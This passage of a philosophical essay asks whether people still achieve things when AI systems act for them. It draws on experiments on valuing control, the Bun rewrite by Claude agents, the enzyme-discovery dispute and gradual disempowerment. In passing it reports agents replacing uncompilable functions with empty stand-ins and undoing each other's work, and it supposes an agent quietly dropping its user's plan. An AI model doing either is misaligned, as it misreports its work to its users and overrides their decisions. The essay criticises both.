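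The Wish test is close to Sen's idea of effective freedom, so people can pass it without doing anything, as the resident did when the AI-run public agency cleaned the river. The test still excludes flukes. For example, she would merely have been lucky if her own agent had misread her message, complained about a different river and targeted the right factory by accident.

The resident clearly fails Effort, and typing one sentence is far too easy to be an achievement in Bradford's sense. She could claim credit for phrasing it well, since some people do get much better results from AI systems than others, but phrasing matters less the better a system guesses what people mean.

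Answerability concerns blame, and blame and credit don't always go together. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, although no employee had written the answer. The philosopher Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023) that people who use AI to write can deserve full blame for a bad text but less than full credit for a good one. Dog owners are likewise held responsible for bites they didn't inflict. So even if the resident would have to answer for a ruined field, it doesn't follow that she cleaned the river.

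The decisions someone made are the best guide to how large a part they played. The resident made one real decision, and it helped bring about the result, so she has some instrumental success, but very little. How much her part is worth depends more on effort, and by that measure it is worth almost nothing.

### The achievement gap

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation leaves people who keep their jobs with less of it. They see this as the reverse of a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias used in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. If such a machine behaves in ways nobody could predict or control, it may be unfair to blame anyone for the harm. It may be equally hard to credit anyone when a machine does something good.

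The argument depends largely on Effort. To achieve something at work, a person has to produce something valuable through her ability and exertion, not by luck. AI systems often take over the part of a job that demands that ability and exertion. Suppose a radiologist used to search scans for tumours, but an AI system now finds them more reliably than she did, and she confirms its findings and signs the reports. Her patients do better and she still plays a part, but when a tumour is caught early, she can no longer think that her trained eye saved someone.

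One reply is that people often get credit for directing other people's work. A film director may never touch the camera, and an architect lays no bricks. On this view, the radiologist's new job is to direct the system, and she can do it well or badly.

How well the comparison works depends on how much the person decides. A director chooses the cast and the takes, and an architect's drawings settle most of what distinguishes a house from others. Patrons usually decide much less. Pope Julius II commissioned the Sistine Chapel ceiling, and by Michelangelo's account he first asked for the twelve apostles and then let Michelangelo paint what he liked. We say that Julius commissioned the ceiling and Michelangelo painted it. The resident who delegated her cleanup is like a patron, and so is the radiologist if she signs whatever the system reports.

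A similar question comes up in copyright law. In 1884 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Napoleon Sarony was the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde, or whether the camera had only recorded what stood in front of it. The Court ruled for Sarony because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume, draperies and light. In 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that people who only write prompts for today's AI systems don't control the output closely enough to be its authors. Copyright law doesn't measure achievement, but the Court and the Office both looked at how much of the result the person had decided.

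The comparison with patrons also shows why Danaher and Nyholm call the problem a gap. Michelangelo gets the credit that Julius doesn't. But if an AI system paints the ceiling and its patron only asked for apostles, perhaps nobody has achieved anything, unless we credit the engineers who built the system or the painters whose pictures it learned from.

The role of people who direct AI systems may also shrink. Good actors still need a director, because someone has to choose among the many ways a film could go. But much of the work of supervising an AI system is catching its mistakes, and better systems make fewer of them. So the reply holds for people who decide what the result should be like, but probably only for now for people who just check it.

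None of this gives the radiologist a reason to refuse the system. Refusing it would repeat the relief worker's mistake. Danaher and Nyholm can say both that she should use the system and that she has lost something.

### When an AI system assists someone

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, ask whether an AI system assists the person it is meant to help, a question that comes before any result. Their formal model builds on Sen's work. In it, a system benefits someone weakly if it lets her do something she prefers, however trivial, as when a smart speaker plays music without her having to find her phone. To assist her, it must either give her better access to basic capabilities, such as bodily health, or improve the best lives open to her, as judged by her own considered values.

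The model gives each option a separate score for each of a person's goals and doesn't add the scores into one number. One option is better than another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. This makes the model useful for people with own-part goals.

The neighbour, for example, wants a clean river and wants to take part in cleaning it. Suppose that the best he can do now is a volunteer cleanup, which scores 6 for the river and 5 for his part, or (6, 5). Three AI systems would affect him differently:

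- One shows the volunteers where the pollution is worst. His cleanup now scores (8, 5), which is better for one goal and no worse for the other, so the system assists him.
- Another offers to do the whole job, which would score (10, 0). He can still choose (6, 5), so he has lost nothing, but the new option isn't better than the old one, because it is worse for his part. London and Heidari's formula doesn't count this as assistance. Their explanation in words is more generous, and seems to count any new way of carrying out a life plan that leaves the old ones open.
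- A third cleans the river without asking, so that only (10, 0) is left. This fails even their minimum condition for a permissible interaction, which requires the system to leave him something at least as good as each of the best options he had before.

The last result is hard to accept. The families downstream need clean water, and giving it to them shouldn't be wrong just because one man wishes to help. London and Heidari look at one person at a time and leave largely open whose interests count, so the model needs some way of weighing the neighbour's loss against everyone else's gain. It works better for goals that are mostly a person's own business. They discuss an older woman in the early stages of cognitive decline, for whom cooking may be a creative pleasure or just a way to stay independent. Delivered meals would be enough if she only wants to stay independent, but not if she enjoys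 cooking as a creative activity. A system that plans the menu, checks the cupboards and talks her through the recipe would help in either case.

London and Heidari judge the options people have before they choose, not what happens afterwards, so their account can't settle whose success a result is. An agent that cleans the river on the resident's instruction has truly assisted her, since she wanted only a clean river, but she has done almost nothing herself.

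But their account bears on which decisions an agent should leave to people. They imagine a man so absorbed in conversation on a subway platform that he steps onto the wrong train, and a friend who drags him off. The friend is justified because he knows where the man wants to go, the man hasn't noticed his mistake, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off does little harm. An AI agent working on a river for months has plenty of time to tell its user what it thinks. If it quietly drops her plan because it thinks she would prefer another, it fails the condition that there be no time to tell her, even if it is right about her preference.

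### One engineer and sixty-four Claudes

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner had AI agents rewrite Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, in the programming language Rust. He had begun Bun in 2021 in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs. The agents took eleven days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year and would have had to stop fixing bugs in the meantime. "We never would've done that," he writes. Sumner isn't a neutral witness, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude, the model he used.

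He ran about fifty workflows, each a loop in which one instance of Claude wrote or repaired some code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. At the peak, 64 instances were working at once. Sumner's policy was to correct the instructions that produced bad code and not the code itself. His own part included the following:

1. He decided to convert the whole program at once, and to keep the new code so close to the old that his team could still maintain it.
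2. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns in the Zig code into Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other instances.
3. He tried the method on three files before he let the agents loose on all 1,448.
4. When instances of Claude began undoing one another's work, he had the workflow forbid the commands responsible. When they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, he tightened the rules for the reviewers.
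5. He read much of the new code beside the old, checked that the tests were really running, and merged the new version.

Sumner passes Decisions easily, and he is much more like a film director than a patron. The software developer Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Sumner also passes Effort, though the effort was different from what he put into the original Bun. That began as his line-by-line translation of another program from Go into Zig, without AI, which took the patience to translate thousands of lines. For the rewrite, he needed to know which of the agents' mistakes mattered. He spent less effort than three engineers would have spent in a year, so on Bradford's account the rewrite may be a smaller achievement than theirs would have been, although their version would never have happened.

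Sumner could hand over so much because he could say precisely what would count as success. Bun's existing tests make over a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the new version had to do what the old one did. Whoever wrote those tests also contributed to the rewrite, even if they had never thought about Rust. The tests didn't catch everything, and Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced. His team was responsible for fixing them, and all have since been fixed.

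Sumner's stated motives suggest that he mainly wanted the outcome. He was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes, and he didn't want to make the old code safer with home-made tools that would be clumsier than Rust and guarantee less. So he has a good deal of instrumental success, though his goal didn't require any.

### The enzymes and the Copenhagen group

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a discovery its agents made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool. The agents were searching for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the scientists asked for "interesting new examples", and 950 agents spent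 21 hours searching a huge DNA database. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a repeating pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

The scientists gave the agents five examples of such enzymes to start from. According to the company's account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the agents then decided which leads to pursue and people did the laboratory work. In one experiment, described in Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the scientists put the repeating DNA into *E. coli* and confirmed that it produces small RNA molecules. They haven't shown that the enzyme works, or what the system is for.

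Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that a 2023 patent filing, which lists him as a co-inventor, includes them. His group hadn't published its findings, but it had used Claude for years to write code and draft manuscripts, and he had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the system. He suspects that this information helped to train later models, though he admits that he can't be sure and that coincidences happen. Anthropic denies this, saying that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no published work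 on the system.

Mestre's claim affects what Anthropic's scientists can say about their own part, whether or not his suspicion is right. They meet Wish only loosely, because they wanted new examples of a kind of enzyme and nobody had this one in mind. Their decisions were few but not trivial, since they chose where to look and which experiments to run. They also had to answer for the announcement when Mestre challenged it. They do worst on Difference, because if his group had found the same system, the agents may only have brought the news forward by months.

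Mestre's position is almost the opposite of the resident's. He put in years of skilled work, but what he wanted had no influence on what Anthropic's agents did. If his goal was for biologists to know about the system, he is getting what he wanted. If he hoped to be the one who announced it, that was an own-part goal, and the agents have prevented him from achieving it, however they found the enzymes. Even if his drafts had guided them, making him an unknowing cause of Anthropic's discovery, Crocker's account wouldn't make him an agent in it, because he didn't contribute on purpose. That is a good reason not to treat a person's causal contribution as the whole of her part, but it wouldn't justify leaving out his name.

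### When the person only sets the goal

Sumner and Anthropic's scientists both gave AI agents a goal, but Sumner's was far more specific. He wanted a particular program in a particular language, and he had a million checks to test the result. The scientists' request left the agents to judge what was interesting. Someone who gives a vague goal lets the AI choose part of the result as well as the steps, so less of the result is her doing, even if she is delighted with it.

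Choosing a goal can also be most of the work. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert presented ten unsolved problems at a congress in Paris, from a list of 23 that he later published, and mathematicians spent much of the following century on them. He still gets credit for knowing which questions would be fruitful, and the people who solved the problems get credit for the solutions. An AI system could now solve such problems, but someone with Hilbert's judgement would still have done something difficult in choosing them, whereas the resident needed no such judgement to notice that her river was dirty.

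She could have a larger part in the success without filing the complaints herself. Her agent might have come back with three plans: close the factory and cost two hundred people their jobs, keep it open but take five years, or add a charge to every household's water bill. Choosing between them might take her an evening and a few awkward conversations. She would know no more about water chemistry than before, but she would have decided what the town gave up for its river, and her neighbours would be right to hold her responsible for that choice.

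## Evidence on whether people value their own part

The neighbour could show how much he values his part in the river cleanup by saying how long he would keep the public agency's boats waiting. Economists and psychologists have given volunteers similar choices involving money or small objects. People often give up something to decide or make things themselves, but usually not much, and many give up nothing.

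A person may also keep a task for reasons other than valuing her own part. She may overrate her ability, distrust whoever would do the task instead, expect to be blamed if it goes wrong, or depend on doing it for her pay or reputation. If a reliable AI system could do the task without exposing her to blame or reducing her income, all of these reasons would disappear, so it matters how reluctant she would still be to hand it over.

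### Paying to decide

People usually want to make decisions because they expect better results. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated this motive from valuing the decision for its own sake. Students in Zurich played a game in pairs. One player could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or she could let the other player do both. Effort cost money and raised the chance that the project would succeed. She had to state the minimum effort the other player must make for her to let him take over. At that minimum, she found two gambles equally attractive, one with her in charge and one with him in charge.

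Each player later priced the same two gambles as ordinary lotteries, with no decision for anyone to make. If players cared only about the money, the two prices should have matched. On average, they valued the gamble in which the other player had been in charge about 17 percent more, which was the extra they had demanded for giving up the decision. Bartling and colleagues conclude that the large majority of their participants valued deciding for its own sake.

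Overconfidence can't explain this result, because the chance of success depended only on the effort a player chose, not on skill. Distrust explains little, since she had set the minimum effort herself. But whoever made the decision also affected the other player's earnings, so some players may have enjoyed having power over someone else, and others may have disliked someone else having power over them. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites evidence of the second motive from Neri and Rommeswinkel, who found that people preferred that others not affect their earnings. People with that motive might not mind if a machine made the decision.

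Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, came closer to testing whether people value their own part, because their participants could bet on themselves. The participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, were each going to take a quiz of ten reasoning questions. Before the quiz, each chose between a bet that paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly and one that paid $20 if an anonymous partner answered a different question correctly. Everyone took the quiz, so betting on the partner saved no work.

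The experimenters had already asked participants to estimate their own and their partner's chances, and had given them a financial reason to answer honestly. If a participant thought she had a 60 percent chance and her partner a 70 percent chance, betting on herself cost her $2 on average. Based on these estimates, participants who wanted only to make the most money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of choices. Participants actually did so in 64.9 percent, and on average they were willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of what the bets were worth to bet on themselves.

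An earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), gives a better idea of how much overconfidence contributes. Participants bet on themselves 59.9 percent of the time, but would have done so half the time if they had held accurate beliefs and wanted only money. About two thirds of the difference came from participants overrating their chances relative to their partners'. That leaves about 3.4 percentage points for a preference for control, compared with 8.5 in the published version. With either figure, judging by the students' choices without asking what they believed would have greatly exaggerated how much they valued control.

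Premiums also varied widely between people. The most common premium was zero, but more than a quarter of the participants paid to rely on themselves, and a few paid to avoid it. The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19 on a $20 bet, which is equivalent to accepting a three to six percentage point lower chance of winning. A premium of that size would rarely matter in the delegation sum for the river, where the AI system's chance was sixty points higher than the resident's.

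Participants knew more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, so they may have preferred the bet they understood better. Owens and colleagues tested this by telling some participants how their partner had scored on an earlier quiz and how many previous participants had answered the partner's question correctly. They found little evidence that this information reduced the premium.

The premium may even be too low, because participants could see their own two estimates while they chose, and choosing the option with the lower estimate looks foolish. Another 22 people chose between the two questions without estimating anything, and they bet on themselves more often. Without their estimates, we can't tell whether they valued control more or were just overconfident.

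The experiment's main limitation is that every participant's goal was to get $20, and probably nobody had a considered goal of answering question seven. If a quarter of them would still pay to have the money depend on their own answer, people may pay more when the goal is one they have worked towards for years. They may also pay less, because part of the appeal of a small bet on oneself is fun.

### Boxes, frogs and Lego

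*The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) tested whether people value a thing more when they have worked on it but made no decisions about it. In the first experiment, 52 students at an American university either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected one that was already assembled, then bid for the box with their own money. The experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, so nobody gained by bidding more or less than the box was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average and non-builders 48 cents, a premium of 63 percent. The builders had followed printed instructions and made no choices about the box, so the premium must have come from the work.

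The second experiment used origami frogs and cranes. Builders offered 23 cents for their own creations, while other students offered 5 cents for the same ones and 27 cents for origami by experts. When 14 more students folded cranes, they bid 19 cents on average and expected a typical student to bid 21. They seem to have thought that their cranes were good, so they may have bid more because they overrated their work, not because they valued having made it. The boxes are better evidence, since everyone was bidding on the same factory-made product.

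Working on an object didn't make people value it more unless they ended up with a finished product, and effort alone isn't enough for instrumental success either. In an experiment with 118 students, people who built a small Lego set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. When they had to take their set apart again, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the last experiment, with 39 students, people who finished a storage box bid $1.46 on average. People whom the experimenters stopped two steps before the end bid 59 cents, although they could easily have finished the box at home.

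These samples are small and the goods are cheap. Builders' average bid for an IKEA box was almost twice as high in the last experiment as in the first, which shows how much such figures can vary between small groups. A more basic limitation is that the experimenters told people whether to build. The bids measure how much people value an object after they have made it, and someone can be fond of a bookcase she assembled and still wish she had paid another person to do it. Customers can hire people to assemble furniture through TaskRabbit, a company IKEA bought in 2017.

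It is also unclear what the builders valued. Mochon, Norton and Ariely mention that people may enjoy making things or like owning something unique, but they think people overvalue their creations even when neither reason applies. They think this is because finishing a box makes people feel competent. In their experiments, people whose sense of themselves had just been affirmed got less value from what they made, and people who had been made to doubt their competence were keener to make things themselves. If they are right, the builder cares about the box partly as evidence about herself, which is closer to Williams's would-be Tristan than to the neighbour and his river. She could get the same reassurance from a crossword, so an outcome theorist can treat it as one of the extra results of doing the work.

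### Working with AI

Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, describes four experiments in which Suqing Wu and colleagues studied people's motivation after using generative AI. About 3,500 participants in total did two typical office tasks, such as drafting an email, writing a Facebook post or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. Those who went from working with ChatGPT to working alone reported an 11 percent fall in intrinsic motivation (wanting to do a task for its own sake) and a 20 percent rise in boredom.

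The researchers attribute the fall to people feeling less in charge of what they had produced with ChatGPT, and so less connected to their work. But the fall showed up in the task they did alone, where they had full control. If people valued their own part for itself, we might have expected them to welcome getting it back. A simpler explanation is that writing an email by hand is dull for someone who has just seen a machine write one in seconds. The experiments show that AI can spoil the pleasure of unaided work, but they can't show how much people value that pleasure, because nobody had to give anything up for it.

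Penn State reports on research with about 270 professionals, which found that pasting in AI responses to complete tasks could make people doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. The two feelings may have different causes. Someone who doubts her skills may be worried about her next job, in which case a guaranteed income would make her feel better, but it might not help someone who finds the work meaningless.

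*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compares several ways of dividing creative work between people and AI. It warns managers that leaving people passive in the early creative stages can lower both their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that this may affect better writers more. This is consistent with the view that people value their own part, but writers could also be dissatisfied because the work got worse. The evidence would be stronger if satisfaction had fallen while quality stayed the same or improved.

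Research on ownership faces a related difficulty, because people can feel less ownership of something without minding. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) mention in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that people who publish text ghostwritten by AI report a weaker sense of owning it, and that young professionals feel they have accomplished less when ChatGPT takes away the challenge. The weaker sense of ownership may simply be accurate, since people who used AI to write did write less. The resident who typed one sentence could truthfully say that the cleanup doesn't feel like hers and still be content. In ghostwriting experiments by Fiona Draxler and colleagues, many people who didn't feel they owned the text still presented themselves as its authors, so they may have cared more about the credit than about the writing.

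### Which tasks people hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of American workers about tasks they did in their own jobs, conducted between January and May 2025. The results cover 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 computer tasks. After thinking about whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of the tasks. About 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6 percent averaged 2 or less.

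In 69 percent of the responses that leaned towards automation, workers said that it would free their time for higher-value work. Nearly half mentioned that the task was repetitive, and the same share expected the quality to improve. About a quarter found the task stressful. People who hand over a task to make time for better work may still care a good deal about their own part. They are choosing where to contribute, like the relief worker who leaves the convoys to start work on another famine.

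Shao and colleagues also recorded short interviews, and 28.0 percent of the workers expressed fears or other negative feelings when they talked about using AI in their daily work. Within this group, the three most common concerns separate motives that a single rating would mix together:

- 45.0 percent doubted that AI systems were accurate, capable or reliable.
- 23.0 percent feared losing their jobs.
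- 16.3 percent missed human qualities, which included the human touch, creative control and making their own decisions.

The last group makes up fewer than 5% of all the workers. This probably underestimates how many people value their own part, because the workers answered an open question about how they imagined using AI and were not asked directly whether they would mind being left out. Still, distrust was almost three times as common. AI agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, and distrust based on poor performance should fade as they improve, but better performance gives people no reason to stop wanting to make their own decisions.

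Workers generally wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues treat this as a desire for human agency, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker could answer "a lot" simply because she expected the system to make mistakes, so these answers are better evidence about trust than about what people value. The same problem affects the finding that in 45.2 percent of the occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI.

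Wheeler and colleagues extended this kind of survey to other areas of life. They wrote 45 scenarios covering nine areas, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each of 289 American adults who had used AI judged one scenario from every area. People were more willing to hand over tasks in travel and communication than in mental health, physical health and professional work. Many wanted the AI agent to do most of a task while they kept the final say.

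This survey also gives the clearest sign that some people value their own part, because Wheeler and colleagues examined several motives together. People who trusted the agent more, or expected to save money, wanted more automation. People who thought automation would take away some of their personal fulfilment wanted less, even after accounting for trust. Worries about privacy made no independent difference. So distrust and cost don't seem to explain all the reluctance. The answers are hypothetical, though, and the method finds associations but can't establish causes. For example, people who already disliked the idea of an AI agent might have agreed with every worry in the questionnaire.

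Wheeler and colleagues imagine Maya, who lets an agent answer her landlord and rebook a flight, but hesitates when it offers to write up her therapy journal, adjust her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay. She might have a different reason each time. Writing the journal may be part of the therapy, so a machine that wrote it perfectly would defeat the purpose. With the medication, she probably just wants the right dose, and might hand the task over once she was sure of getting it. With the pay negotiation, she may worry about what her manager would think of an AI agent negotiating for her. People who responded to the survey's health scenarios could have had any of these reasons, so their low ratings don't show that people want to look after their health themselves.

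The two surveys suggest that people willingly hand over tasks that are repetitive or only a means to something else, such as booking a flight to get to a wedding. These come close to outcome-only goals. People hold on more tightly to tasks they find fulfilling, but also to tasks in which a mistake would have serious consequences, and the surveys separate these two groups only roughly. People's survey answers may also differ from what they do. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of Claude use in the data that Shao and colleagues compared, though those workers may have had no access to it or found it unsuited to their jobs.

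### Advisers and delegates

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, watched people choose between degrees of AI involvement while they played for gains. Their 243 participants played a trading game in groups of three. The players held chips of different colours, which were worth different amounts to each of them, and they took turns to propose swaps. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model:

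1. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
2. A Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
3. A Delegate made the move for her.

Players could also choose not to use the AI on any turn. Of the players, 44 percent preferred the Advisor and only 19 percent the Delegate, but groups' total earnings were significantly higher only with the Delegate. The AI model's proposals created more value than the players' own in all three games, but players with the Advisor or the Coach kept altering or ignoring them.

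Players seem to have given up results for control, but this isn't certain. Much of the benefit of delegating went to other people, since the earnings of players who weren't using the AI rose by 21.6 percent when others used the Delegate. The evidence that delegating also benefited the player who did it is weaker, and Zhu and colleagues call it suggestive. A player who preferred the Advisor may therefore have lost little herself. She may also have overrated her own trading, or not noticed that the Delegate did better. To find out, the experimenters would have had to ask players what they expected to earn with each kind of help, as Owens and colleagues did for the quiz. Players who changed the Advisor's proposals may not have been giving up results for control either. Zhu and colleagues think they were often making the proposals fit cautious social norms, and someone who wanted a trade to look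 fair had a different goal from the one the AI model was pursuing.

*Don't patronize me!* also cites experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey that are harder to explain by distrust. People refused to use an algorithm that predicted outcomes far better than they did, but accepted it if they could adjust its predictions slightly. A small adjustment offers little protection from a bad algorithm, so it should hardly have mattered if distrust were the whole reason. People may have misjudged how much their adjustment would help, but the pattern is easier to explain if they wanted to be an author of the result.

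A token part can apparently be enough in baking too. Norton and colleagues recount that American housewives resisted instant cake mixes in the 1950s because the mixes made baking too easy, and that manufacturers then changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg. They acknowledge that sales probably rose for other reasons as well. But if adding an egg or making a two-point adjustment satisfies people, they may want only a small part, which a designer could give them while keeping most of the benefit of delegation. This would be a deception, like the bottles on the riverbank, only if the adjustment did nothing.

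None of these experiments measures fear of blame directly, and its effect is hard to predict. Owens and colleagues cite several experiments in which people delegated a harmful decision so that someone else would be blamed for it. If fear of blame makes people delegate more, the experiments underestimate how much people value their own part. But Air Canada couldn't shift the blame to its chatbot, and someone who expects to answer for what her AI agent does has a reason to keep watching it, even if she has no wish to take part.

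### The experiment that would isolate the question

To find out whether people value their own part for itself, an experimenter would have to keep the outcome, odds and effort the same and change only who brings the outcome about. The quiz experiment by Owens and colleagues comes close. The $20 prize and the work were the same whether participants relied on themselves or on a partner, and participants had stated what they thought the odds were. To test the question for AI, the experiment would need a goal that people care about and an AI system in place of the partner.

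One version could go like this:

1. Each participant names a charity that she cares about. The charity will receive $100 if someone solves a puzzle.
2. She solves practice puzzles, and the experimenters tell her how often she succeeds. They give the AI system puzzles hard enough to bring it down to the same rate.
3. Everyone tries to solve a final puzzle, and so does the AI system. Only one of the two answers will count.
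4. She says how much of her own fee for taking part she would pay to have her answer count. A random price then determines whether she buys, as it did with the storage boxes.

She pays from her own fee because paying out of the donation would repeat the relief worker's mistake. A person who refused to take money from a charity for the sake of her own role might still value that role. The design would handle the other motives as follows:

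| Other motive | How the experiment deals with it |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | She has seen her own success rate, and she earns a bonus for estimating both chances accurately |
| Distrust of the machine | Another group chooses between their own answer and a lottery with the same odds |
| Fear of blame | Nobody else learns whose answer counted, including the charity |
| Pay and status | Her fee doesn't depend on her performance, and nobody sees her score |
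| Avoiding work | She has to attempt the puzzle whichever answer counts |

If she would pay the same to replace the AI system as to replace the lottery, the machine isn't what bothers her. If she would pay to replace only the system, her reason is that she dislikes machines deciding, not that she values her own part. A third group could choose between their own answer and another person's.

One more group could pay to raise the chance that their own answer counts, without ever learning whether it did. This would distinguish people who want to have helped from people who want to feel that they helped. Someone who paid would care about her own part even without learning whether she had played one, as Parfit cared about the stranger's recovery. Mochon and colleagues' competence explanation couldn't easily account for her choice, because an answer that may not have counted wouldn't show that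 she was competent.

Neither a large payment nor a zero payment in this experiment would settle how much the negotiator's ten years are worth, because half an hour of puzzles offers little of the difficulty and understanding that matter on Bradford's account. Experimenters could make a similar offer to volunteers who have spent years restoring a real river, but they could not promise the same odds or the same cost whoever did the work.

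## Whether outcomes keep matching people's goals without their part

Suppose the resident wants a clean river but doesn't value taking part for its own sake. The AI-run public agency has cleaned the river without her, so the outcome view implies that she has everything she wanted. She also wants the river to be clean in ten years, and by then the agency, the town and her own wishes may all have changed. If outcomes gradually stop matching people's goals once nobody takes part in producing them, she has a reason to take part.

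Realized success doesn't depend on instrumental success in every single case, since the agency cleaned the river without her. Over time, it is more plausible that it does. There may be nobody who can correct the agency when it goes wrong, or she may never find out what she really wants. She may also end up satisfied only because she has learned to want less.

### Losing the means of correction

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. Applied to a government, the argument goes like this:

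1. Citizens influence their government on purpose, for example by voting, protesting and going on strike.
2. The government also needs them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. It pays for schools because it needs skilled workers, and it hesitates to order soldiers to fire on a crowd because they may refuse.
3. AI systems take over more of this work. The government now collects most of its taxes from companies that run on AI, and machines do much of the policing.
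4. Neglecting citizens costs the government less than it used to, so officials who would rather spend the money elsewhere meet less resistance.
5. Citizens notice that things are getting worse, but their strikes stop nothing, and the police can predict and break up their protests. They still vote, but the politicians they elect rely on AI systems to draft the laws and carry them out.

A society can drift away from what people want without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can happen even while every AI system in the society follows its own instructions. For example, one system might keep a river clear while another, at a water company, sells most of the water upstream, leaving the river clear but nearly empty.

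The government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the government for their income just when it had stopped depending on their taxes.

The closest precedents are rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar revenue and tax their citizens lightly. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as governments that can afford to be less responsive, since they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy, probably helped by having been one before it found the oil. Governments also look after pensioners, whose labour they don't need, because pensioners vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Those younger voters still pay taxes and staff the army, though. No country has yet had a government that needs hardly any of its people,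 so we don't know how strong the effect would be.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The most extreme version, in which machines replace people almost everywhere, does depend on that assumption, but the worry about a single agency depends on much less. If the town's water chemist has retired and the volunteers who tested the water have disbanded, the residents have already lost their means of correcting the agency, even if AI never improves again.

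The argument gives people a reason to keep the power to correct outcomes, which is different from playing a part in each one. The agency might behave well because the resident could vote or use her right to see the water readings, even if she never does either. But people lose such powers if nobody uses them. Someone who has never read a water report won't recognise a false one, so at least some residents have to take part some of the time.

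### Finding out what to want

So far the resident's goal has stayed fixed while the river changed. But goals also change, and people often discover them by pursuing something. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen writes of democracy's "constructive role in the creation of values and norms". Alkire quotes this passage and extends the point to agency in general. On this view, people work out what to value partly by arguing with each other in public and trying things.

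Sen applies this to family size, and *Marx and Sen on Freedom* mentions his interest in women helping to form values about reproduction. China introduced its one-child policy in 1979. The Indian state of Kerala, where most women could read and people discussed family size openly, used no compulsion. By 1991 the average number of children per woman had fallen from 2.8 to 2.0 in China and from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala. The results were similar, but many couples in Kerala had come to want smaller families, while officials in China overrode those who wanted larger ones. Kerala also had good health care and schools, so we can't credit the change to discussion alone.

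Suppose the resident had led a campaign instead of leaving the river to the agency:

1. She starts out wanting clear water, because the brown water is what she can see from the bridge.
2. To get it, she has to talk to other people. Anglers tell her that the eels have gone, and tenants near the bank worry that a prettier river will raise their rents.
3. She finds that she cares about the eels and the tenants.
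4. She ends up wanting a living river in a town where the same people can still afford to live.

If the agency had delivered clear water in the first month, that would have counted as realized success by her original goal. But she might never have formed her later goal, because much of her reflection would have taken place during the campaign.

But pursuing a goal can also make the goal worse. After three years of fighting the factory's owner, she might care more about ruining him than about the river. Sen's point mainly concerns discussion, so the residents could in principle do the talking and leave the cleaning to machines. This would preserve most, but not all, of what the campaign taught her, because the anglers knew about the eels from years of standing in the water.

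### When goals shrink to fit

Constant longing is hard to live with, so people may stop wanting what they never expect to get. Philosophers call the resulting desires "adaptive preferences." One of Sen's examples comes from a survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 percent of widows did, although Sen saw no reason to think they were healthier. Anyone who judged the widows' lives by their complaints would have concluded that they needed no help.

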